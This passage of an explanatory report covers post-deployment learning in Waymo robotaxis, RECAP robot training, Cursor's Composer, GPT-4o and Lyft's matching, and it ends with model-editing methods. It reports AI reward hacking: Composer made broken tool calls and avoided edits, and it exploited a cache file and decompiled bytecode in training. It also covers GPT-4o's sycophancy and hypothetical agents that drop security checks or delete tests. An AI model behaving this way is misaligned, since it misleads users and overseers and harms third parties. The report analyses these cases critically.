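In early December the district offered Waymo buses and a parking lot for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars and he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and by his account Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Waymo described the session to FOX 7 Austin as "collaborative data collection" on different light patterns and conditions, which sounds more like collecting examples it had too few of than testing finished software.

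Either way, four hours could not have shown that the fault was gone. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars get past thousands of school buses safely every week. If a fault appeared in one encounter out of 1,000, a test of 100 encounters would miss it about nine times out of ten. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the company would need about 3,000 encounters. Those encounters would need the same mix of streets, light and impatient traffic as in real use, and a test with buses in a parking lot lacks the impatient traffic.

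Peña also said that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Waymo's 24 citations were a small share of the more than 7,000 that the Austin police had issued for passing school buses, but the police pointed out that about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first half of the school year did not receive a second citation. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers in this way is a little unfair, because its cars together encounter far more buses than any one person does. A fair test would use violations per encounter, and neither side supplied that figure for Austin. The police are still right about learning, because a driver who gets a ticket usually changes at once, while Waymo had to find a cause, write a correction, validate it and install it on about 3,000 cars. It then found that the correction did not cover every way its cars could pass a school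 bus.

### Restricting the cars while the correction is unproven

In its letter, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. It had some reason to, since by its own figures its cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and some of its passengers would otherwise have travelled with a human driver. But unlike a software correction, a restriction of this kind works before anyone understands the fault.

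Waymo did use restrictions for a different fault a few months later. In May 2026 it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. The permanent remedy was still in development, but Waymo had already tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

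Floods are less frequent than school runs, so that restriction reduced service much less than suspending it for eight hours every school day. A narrower restriction might have been possible in Austin too, such as keeping cars off streets with bus stops during those hours, though it would have required up-to-date bus routes from the district.

### The position in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced that it had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy from an earlier recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. NHTSA will also examine what caused those later incidents.

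Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That would be a marked change from the previous autumn, but the claim is Waymo's own, and the period includes a summer when few school buses were running. A citation also requires a camera on the bus and a police officer to review the footage.

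Most of the incidents came after the correction, but that doesn't by itself mean that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year has passed since. A lower rate over a much longer time could produce more incidents. Calculating the rate requires the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars encountered, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency's filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential. The later incidents do show that the November update did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Whether it fixed the particular fault that Waymo had diagnosed is still unknown, and NHTSA can ask for another recall if it decides that the remedy fell short.

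## Robots that learn from their own successes and failures

Waymo's engineers had to search millions of miles of driving for a few useful seconds, but the developers of a laundry-folding robot can see every few minutes whether it has folded a shirt. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, trains its model pi-star-0.6 on such results using a method called RECAP, described in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

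The model has nearly 5 billion weights. It takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "make me an espresso", and produces movements for two robot arms. Developers usually train such models to imitate people who operate the arms by remote control.

Physical Intelligence's web page about its model, *π*0.6* (2025), explains why imitation alone is unreliable. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any demonstration, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. Training it to copy its own attempts would teach it to repeat those mistakes, so developers need a way to separate good actions from bad ones.

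### Demonstrations, corrections and attempts

RECAP starts with demonstrations. The company pre-trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then added demonstrations of the particular task.

Next, the robot tries the task itself. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake, so the recording shows how to recover from the model's own errors. In other attempts, the robot works alone, and a person marks the result as a success or failure.

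Corrections work best for large mistakes. Amin and colleagues note that an expert taking over disrupts the robot's work, that experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections can't easily teach the robot to work a little faster. In T-shirt folding, the robot became almost as fast as the experts, which made it hard to correct.

### How a value function measures progress

A failure label at the end of an attempt doesn't identify the action that caused the failure. If the robot grips the handle of an espresso machine's coffee holder at the wrong angle, the problem may appear only when it tries to insert the holder. RECAP addresses this with a value function, a second, smaller network that uses the images and the instruction to estimate how well the task is going.

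In the simplest version, the value is the chance of success. Suppose the robot is holding the coffee holder badly and the estimate is 0.4. It adjusts its grip and the estimate rises to 0.7. The action's advantage is the change:

advantage = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3

A bad grip that lowered the estimate from 0.4 to 0.1 would have an advantage of −0.3, even if the robot later recovered and made the coffee.

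RECAP's value function also takes time into account. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large fixed penalty. For every moment in a recording, the training software counts the points that the robot went on to lose, and the network learns to predict that number. The software then compares moments 50 steps apart:

advantage = −50 + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the network expects the task to take another 4,000 steps, and 50 steps later it expects another 3,900:

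advantage = −50 + (−3,900) − (−4,000) = 50

The robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it had dropped the coffee holder and the estimate had risen to 4,600 steps, the advantage would have been −650. The real system also divides the values by the task's maximum length, so long and short tasks use the same scale.

### Training on good and bad actions together

The software labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and gives the model this text as an extra input. The model learns to produce either kind of action, depending on the label. When the robot is working, the label is always positive, so the model produces the kind of action that went with good results in training.

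Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold for a positive label so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. A positive label therefore doesn't quite mean better than average. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to about 10 per cent, because the robot already succeeded most of the time and they wanted it to learn from the fastest work.

Corrections always get a positive label, on the assumption that the expert is right. But the expert can be wrong, as when a Waymo remote worker incorrectly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

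### The weights change between batches

The weights stay fixed while the robot works. The team collects a batch of attempts, retrains the value function and then the model, and uses the new version to collect the next batch. Each retraining uses all the data gathered for the task so far, but starts from the pre-trained checkpoint instead of the previous version. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the model from drifting over several rounds.

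The team chose to retrain in batches for convenience, and suggests updating the model in real time as a direction for future work.

### Attempts and results

The table compares the final model with an earlier version that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Experience collected on the robots | Result |
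|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 autonomous attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections, in one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
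| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 600 attempts in each of two rounds | 97% success |

These measurements, which the company made itself, support its claim that throughput doubled on the hardest tasks. Box assembly became slower after the first round and improved only after the second. Success rates ended above 90 per cent on every main task except varied laundry.

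The claims about failures are less consistent. The paper's summary says that failures roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks, while the web page says that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. If it did so and ended above 90 per cent, failures must have fallen from over half of attempts to under a tenth, which is much more than halving.

Amin and colleagues also say the robot in the collar test learned without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for that test. The T-shirt and shorts test is better evidence that a robot can improve from marked attempts alone. On the same data, two standard reinforcement learning methods, AWR and PPO, had much lower throughput than RECAP.

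The paper reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making, but the web page gives 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. Neither explains the difference or gives the number of drinks or failures. The system could evidently keep working for most of a day, but some drinks may have gone wrong. If each attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed, 13 hours would fit 234 attempts, and even a 95 per cent success rate would leave about 12 failures. The web page also reports that robots folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory.

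### When a robot should ask for help

In RECAP an expert has to watch the robot to know when to take over. A company with thousands of robots would need them to ask for help instead. Asking is worthwhile if

(chance of success with help − chance without it) × benefit of success > cost of the interruption

Suppose a finished task saves a person four minutes of work and an interruption takes one minute of their time. If help would raise the robot's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9, it saves an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2 minutes, so the robot should ask. If the chance is already 0.8, raising it to 0.9 saves only 0.4 minutes, so the robot should carry on alone. The robot therefore needs to estimate its chance of success both with and without help.

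Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a model on simulated missions to make this choice. It learned to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. Twenty people then each supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors for three 10-minute sessions, while also checking objects it had detected. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it asked whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds, and in the third the model decided when to ask.

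| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests for help | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored more with fewer interruptions. The participants, most of whom were novices, didn't trust it significantly more. The task also allowed for delays, since a robot stuck in a passage can wait for an answer. A robot arm would have to ask earlier, because it may have dropped a cup by the time its lack of progress is obvious.

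A robot can also ask a larger AI model for help. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested this with an earlier Physical Intelligence model. When the researchers made the robot model continue alone after its first call for help, it succeeded in 78 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent in episodes where it never called. The model tended to call at riskier moments, but most of its calls were unnecessary.

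### Trying new actions safely

A robot can find a better way to do a task only if it sometimes tries something new, which researchers call exploration. While exploring, a robot can break objects, damage itself or injure somebody, whereas a program learning a board game can lose a million times without harm.

In RECAP, new actions come only from random variation in the model's output and from human corrections, so the robot stays close to behaviour that already works fairly well and is unlikely to discover a completely different way to fold a shirt. Amin and colleagues found that pushing the model too strongly towards positive actions could make its movements overly aggressive, so they used moderate settings.

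The training reward is the same for dangerous failures as for harmless ones. Spilling a coffee gets the same score as serving it a second late, and faster work scores higher no matter how hard the arms push. Developers could add a larger penalty for dangerous failures, but the model would learn from that penalty only after some of those failures had happened. A robot working near people therefore also needs protection outside the model, such as ordinary code that limits its speed and force, and a person who can stop it. Practising in a simulator avoids damage, but simulated cloth and liquids don't behave exactly like real ones.

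### Late results and mistaken values

Laundry suits this kind of learning because anyone can inspect the shirt immediately. If a robot fitted a screw that worked loose after a month, the attempt would already have been marked as a success, and the value function would have learned to favour the actions that led to it. A model can also learn to earn a good mark without doing the job properly, which matters for the coding assistant in the next section.

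The value function can be wrong even when the attempts are marked correctly. *SimPT* (2026) points out that RECAP uses the value function to judge the same recordings it was trained on. The network may have partly memorised how each attempt ended instead of learning which situations are promising. *SimPT* instead judges each recording with a value function trained on other recordings, then smooths out rapid changes in the estimates. In tests of a real robot plugging in a network cable, this raised the number of successes from 18 to 24 out of 25 trials.

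### A test with 96 robots

*RePO-VLA* (2026) reports using an open-source reproduction of RECAP because the official code and checkpoints were not available at submission.

The largest outside comparison is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained AgiBot G2 robots on five tasks. Its version of RECAP averaged about 86 per cent success, compared with 81 per cent for the starting model. On one task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success fell from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent, a difference of five trials out of 120 that could easily be chance. The researchers ran only one round of RECAP, whereas Physical Intelligence's box-assembly robots had needed two.

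The study's own method, FERT, takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before a failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. It then trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments. It doesn't use a value function. People still mark each attempt and reset the scene, but they provide no further corrections. The success rate at phone packaging rose to 98.3 per cent with 96 robots contributing but fell below the starting level with only eight, perhaps because there were too few successful examples to match the failures.

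RECAP trains in batches, whereas FERT keeps training while the fleet works. Robots receive updated weights during this time, so different robots may run different versions, including some that have not yet gone through the 120-trial test.

The 96 robots had a fault every 22 minutes on average, about one per robot every 35 hours. Because the software restarted each robot separately, faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time. Some faults were crashed programs or lost connections, so the fault rate doesn't measure mechanical wear. Wear makes old recordings less useful, because the same command moves a loose joint differently. The study did not test how well the model adapts to this.

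### Later versions and different robot bodies

Physical Intelligence has since moved closer to learning in real time. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues train small extra networks on the robot's attempts as it practises a precise movement, such as installing a screw, over a few hours. Other groups have kept RECAP's basic approach and changed the models around it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to humanoid robots in shops, and *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds a network that predicts both what will happen next and how well the task is going.

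RECAP produced a separate specialised model for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model, trained partly on the specialists' recorded experience, matched their success rates and sometimes worked faster. The training data included notes on each attempt's speed and quality, so the model could learn from poor attempts without learning to copy them.

What one robot learns doesn't always help another, even one of the same design. In the AgiBot study, training with corrections on a single robot sometimes made the shared model worse, possibly because the model had adapted to that robot's surroundings and operator. FERT's final tests used two robots that had supplied no training data, but both were also AgiBot G2s.

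Controlling a different robot body is a harder test, since longer or heavier arms may need to fold the same shirt differently. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded about as often as expert operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, but a fairer test of the model's reliability would compare it with people who had practised on the same arms.

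## A coding assistant retrained every few hours

Physical Intelligence's robots made hundreds of attempts at a task between weight updates. Composer, an AI agent that writes and edits software, can receive new weights every five hours. It works in Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026 and renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

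Composer reads files, runs commands and changes code in users' projects, but its weights sit on its developer's servers, so it isn't an edge agent. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. At 16 bytes per trained weight, training all of them would take almost 17 terabytes of memory. Composer is one of the few agents whose developer has described how the weights change repeatedly in response to users.

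### Cursor Tab and the value of suggesting nothing

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept,

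expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance earns −0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to show nothing when the chance is below 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code and suggest more. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor trained the model itself to stop producing suggestions that users were unlikely to accept.

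The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was mostly that they were interrupted less often. For example, if they used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

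### The five-hour cycle

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor extended the method to Composer in 2026. The company serves a checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. The company then runs the new version through test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

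Cursor retrains the model centrally on a very short cycle, and each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it. Cursor can test every version, but if an outside evaluator needed a week, the model they tested would be more than 30 releases old by the time they reported on it.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues argue that it's much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing the agent, who may ask for something vague and then object to the result. Training on real users' responses avoids having to simulate that person.

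The cycle is short mainly to keep the data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the current weights. Tab is trained with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that calculates updates correctly only from such data. Suppose Composer's explanations are too long and users respond badly to the longest ones. One update shortens them to about the right length. The old batch still contains only complaints about long explanations, so training on it again would make the explanations too short. Jackson and colleagues give this overshooting as one reason to collect fresh responses after each update. On-policy training may also cause less forgetting, as it did in the research on language models.

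Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live A/B tests, giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two changes are small. The training also probably rewarded something close to these two measures, so they are better evidence that it worked as designed than that programmers ended up with better software.

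### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Reward hacking means earning a better reward without doing what the developer intended. Cursor reports two cases in Composer.

In the first, Composer learned to make broken tool calls. A tool call is an instruction to another program, such as one that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded every example with a broken call, so the model could avoid the penalty for failing a difficult task by making one. In the second, part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

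The table shows both incentives with made-up numbers. A good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1, so an edit with a 40 per cent chance of being good earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average.

| What the model does | Average reward before the repair | Average reward after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an edit with an 80% chance of being right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Makes an edit with a 40% chance | −0.2 | −0.2 |
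| Makes an edit with a 20% chance | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Produces a broken tool call | 0 (discarded) | −1 |
| Asks a question | 0 | −0.3 |

Before the repair, either way of avoiding an edit is better than attempting one with less than an even chance of success. The model can learn this without ever being rewarded for a broken call. Penalties make honest attempts at hard tasks less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 100 per cent, so broken calls become more likely.

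Cursor repaired the first fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. It also changed the reward to stop the decline in editing, but doesn't explain how. The table shows one possible way, a small penalty for asking questions. With that penalty, trying an edit is better than asking when the edit has a 40 per cent chance of success, but asking is still better at 20 per cent. A penalty of −1 would also remove useful questions, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

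Tab's training also gives a reward of zero for doing nothing, but in Tab's case this is deliberate, because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion, whereas a Composer user has made a request.

Longer tasks make penalties less precise. If the agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one is broken, the final reward barely changes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a remedy for a later version. That version launched on 18 May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The training software inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point of the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint.

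### What users would not notice

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores responses. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore alerts the company to a flaw in its training system.

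This is plausible for faults that hinder the user. For example, a model that splits code into overly small functions to score well on a complexity measure would annoy programmers who had to read it.

Cursor's own cases are weaker support for the claim. The company found the decline in editing through monitoring. Users might not have reported it, because each question could look reasonable on its own and the problem was visible only in the editing rate over many conversations. Cursor doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls. Through monitoring, it also caught reward hacking in simulated training for Composer 2.5. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the programming interface of another developer's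 software. Neither exercise involved users.

Harms are most likely to go undetected when they leave the user satisfied. For example, a programmer asks for a page that shows customers their invoices, and the agent leaves out the check that an invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. The programmer tries the page, sees the right invoice and moves on. The edit stays in the code and nobody sends a dissatisfied message, so the agent gets a good reward for a security hole. The hole harms the shop's customers, who have never used Cursor. An agent that deletes an inconvenient test, or copies the same code into five files, may also get a good reward, leaving the problems to whoever maintains the program next year.

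Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is far too soon for most of these problems to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge finished work. That should give clearer feedback on whether the program does its job, but it won't expose a security hole that takes months to find. Later training could also make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests, and users are unlikely to complain about that.

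Cursor's argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. If the reward did, there would be no reward hacking to catch. Even a perfect measure of what users want would leave out what the shop's customers want.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, although it updated the model much less often, with five major updates to GPT-4o's behaviour in about a year. The April update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* relates sycophancy to reward hacking, because a model can learn to make its answers look better to human judges without improving them.

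OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, each with its own weight. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the reward, the candid answer wins:

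candid = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

flattering = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

If the two signals count equally, the candid answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

The update also included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers at OpenAI said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the users' positive response against the testers' unease and released the update.

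The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

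The A/B test failed to reveal the problem here because it measured whether people liked the new model, and people liked being flattered. Cursor's A/B figures also rely on users' reactions, but they are less exposed to this because users are unlikely to like code that doesn't run.

OpenAI at least had one suspicious update and one earlier version to restore. On Cursor's schedule, nine more releases could go out in the two days OpenAI spent watching its new model. A fault could also build up gradually over many releases. If each release worsened some quality by 0.2 per cent and the tests flagged only drops of more than 1 per cent, every release would pass, but after a week the loss would be about 6.6 per cent. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint, as well as with the last release, would catch this if the tests measured the quality that was declining.

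### The case for learning that never stops

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi draw a much more optimistic lesson from Cursor. Their objection to freezing models applies to what Behdin and colleagues call measurable deployment, in which a complex world is combined with a reward signal that continues after release. They give four reasons why what the agent learned before release won't be enough:

- The agent's own actions change its surroundings. A recommendation system, for example, changes what its users like.
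- The world changes for other reasons, such as the seasons, worn parts or shifts in a market.
- People change the goal, perhaps because of a new law or safety rule.
- The agent meets something that was never in its training.

They illustrate the second with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. Throughout a run of 250,000 steps, one agent kept learning how hard to push the pendulum to keep it upright. Frozen copies of that agent, saved every 30,000 steps, performed worse as the friction grew, while the learning agent stayed near the best possible performance. Without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the learning agent. So the benefit of constant learning depends on how much the world changes between releases. In this experiment, the researchers chose the rate of rusting.

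The paper cites two real products as evidence. It uses Cursor Tab mainly as an example of novelty, because the tool constantly encounters unfamiliar code. Lyft's matching system is mainly an example of actions that change the environment, because each match moves a driver.

### What Lyft's system learned

Lyft's system is the better example of learning without a release cycle. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that it estimates how much a driver in a given place and at a given time will earn over the next few hours. After each match, it corrects the estimate:

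new value = old value + learning rate × (fare + value at the destination − old value)

Suppose a driver in Oakland has an estimated value of $225 and gets a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the value is $210. The trip and the new location are together worth $255, which is $30 more than the estimate, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the Oakland value rises to $228. The real formula also discounts later earnings. When a driver waits without getting a trip, the local value falls slightly. Every few seconds, Lyft uses the latest values to choose the next group of matches.

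The updates change a set of dollar estimates that engineers can draw on a map and check against common sense. The engineers decided against a neural network for this because it wasn't transparent enough for such a critical part of the service. Composer has a trillion weights, which engineers can't check this way.

Lyft tested the system for a month by switching it on and off for whole regions at a time. It couldn't give the system to only half the users, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13 per cent, and riders cancelled 3 per cent less often.

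### Why frequent retraining may be enough

Lyft's experiment compared the new system with matching that ignored a driver's future earnings. It didn't include a version that updated the same estimates once a week, as some earlier systems had. The gains may therefore come largely from accounting for future earnings, and the experiment can't show how much the constant updates added. Cursor's results have the same limitation. They suggest that training on users' responses helps, but Cursor's models learn through a series of fixed checkpoints, and Composer's checkpoints have to pass tests before release.

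Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens. They would rather the agent decided when and how to update itself. Composer is a weak case for this, because its developers had to notice that the reward was wrong and rewrite it. An agent that controlled its own updates would have kept learning from the faulty reward. People are also needed when the goal changes, because a reward signal designed under an old law doesn't reflect the new one.

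The first of the four reasons can also be a reason against constant learning. If flattery makes users want more flattery, an agent that learns continuously from their reactions will reinforce the change it caused. A pause between versions gives people time to consider whether the users' new preferences are good for them.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to reward signals that can be trusted, but their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and how often users accept suggestions. Even when these measures are accurate, training on them can reward the wrong behavior, as happened with ChatGPT's ratings. Behdin and colleagues are right that a frozen model isn't automatically safe, since it can fail as the world changes. That is a good reason to retrain often, but it doesn't justify deploying new weights untested, especially when a mistake could injure somebody.

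They do recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learning agent misbehaves. Lyft's fallback was its older matching method, and its month of tests showed that engineers could switch whole cities back to it within hours.

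## Changing one behaviour by editing weights or steering the model

A developer who wants to correct a single behaviour can often avoid a training run, which takes time and may change other behaviours too. For example, OpenAI first corrected its flattering April 2025 model with a new system prompt.

Suppose a delivery robot still tells customers they have 30 days to return a parcel, although the company has cut the limit to 14. The table compares five ways to correct the error.

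| Correction | What changes | How to undo it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or filter | Program code around the model | Switch the rule off | Wordings its author didn't foresee |
| New prompt | Text the model reads each time | Restore the old text | Cases where the model ignores the text |
| Steering vector | The model's internal activity while it runs | Stop adding the vector | Single facts |
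| Different adapter | The added weights | Load the previous adapter | Anything outside the adapter's training |
| Direct weight edit | Some of the model's own weights | Subtract the edit or restore the checkpoint | Consequences of the edited fact |

A developer can undo any of these changes within minutes on a server, but an edge device has to receive both the correction and its reversal over the air, unless it keeps the earlier version.

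A rule that replaces "30 days" with "14 days" would miss "a month" and wrongly change a correct answer about a 30-day battery guarantee. Rules work better for limits that ordinary code can measure, such as a maximum speed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that a filter for private information needs to store the data it is supposed to hide.

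A line in the prompt that gives the new limit also covers "a month", because the model can work out what the line implies. But the model may still give the old answer, especially if the line is one of many. It also has to process the line in every conversation.

Swapping an adapter is quick only if somebody has already trained a suitable one. A company could keep last month's adapter as a fallback, but restoring it would also remove whatever else the robot had learned since.

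### Steering with a vector

A steering vector changes a layer's activations while the model runs. To find one, a developer records the activations on two contrasting sets of examples and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average 4 and 1 when the robot gives long-winded answers, and 2 and 1 when it is brief. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives the vector (−2, 0). Adding half of this vector turns activations of (3, 5) into (2, 5), which moves the model towards brief answers.

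The developer has to find a suitable layer and strength by trial and error. The vector also contains anything else that differed between the two sets. If the brief examples left out safety warnings, the steered robot may leave them out too. Steering works better for changing general tendencies, such as wordiness, than for changing a single fact like the return limit.

A similar change to the weights makes the effect permanent:

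new W = W − α × uuᵀW

Editing a layer's weights can weaken one direction in the layer's output by a chosen share. For example, if the direction lies along the first activation and the share is 5 per cent, an output of (4, 1) becomes (3.8, 1). *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an edit of this kind that weakened the direction separating a model's unfinished answers from its finished ones. Accuracy on new maths problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

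### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which many later methods build on. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring one middle layer's activations at the end of the name recovered 8.7 of those points.

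Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP block, a small two-step network. The first step turns the activations for a word into a list of numbers called the key. The second multiplies the key by a table of weights, W, to produce another list called the value:

value = W × key

The key identifies the subject, here the Space Needle, and the value contains information about it, such as its location in Seattle. ROME changes this location to Paris by editing W so that the same key produces a different value.

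ROME obtains the key k by averaging over short texts that end with the subject's name. It finds the new value v through a gradient search that makes "Paris" likely. This search adjusts v but none of the weights. A single calculation then gives the edit:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × dᵀ ÷ (dᵀk), where d = C⁻¹k

The table C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that the layer usually receives. Multiplying the new W by k shows that the edit works:

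new W × k = Wk + (v − Wk) × (dᵀk ÷ dᵀk) = Wk + v − Wk = v

Suppose W has one row, (2, 3), and the key is (1, 0). The value is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2, and the developer wants 5. If C has no effect, d equals k and the edit adds 3 × (1, 0), so W becomes (5, 3) and the value becomes 5. A key of (0, 1) still gives 3, but the value for (0.5, 1), which partly overlaps with the edited key, goes from 4 to 5.5. C reduces such side effects by turning the edit away from the directions of common keys.

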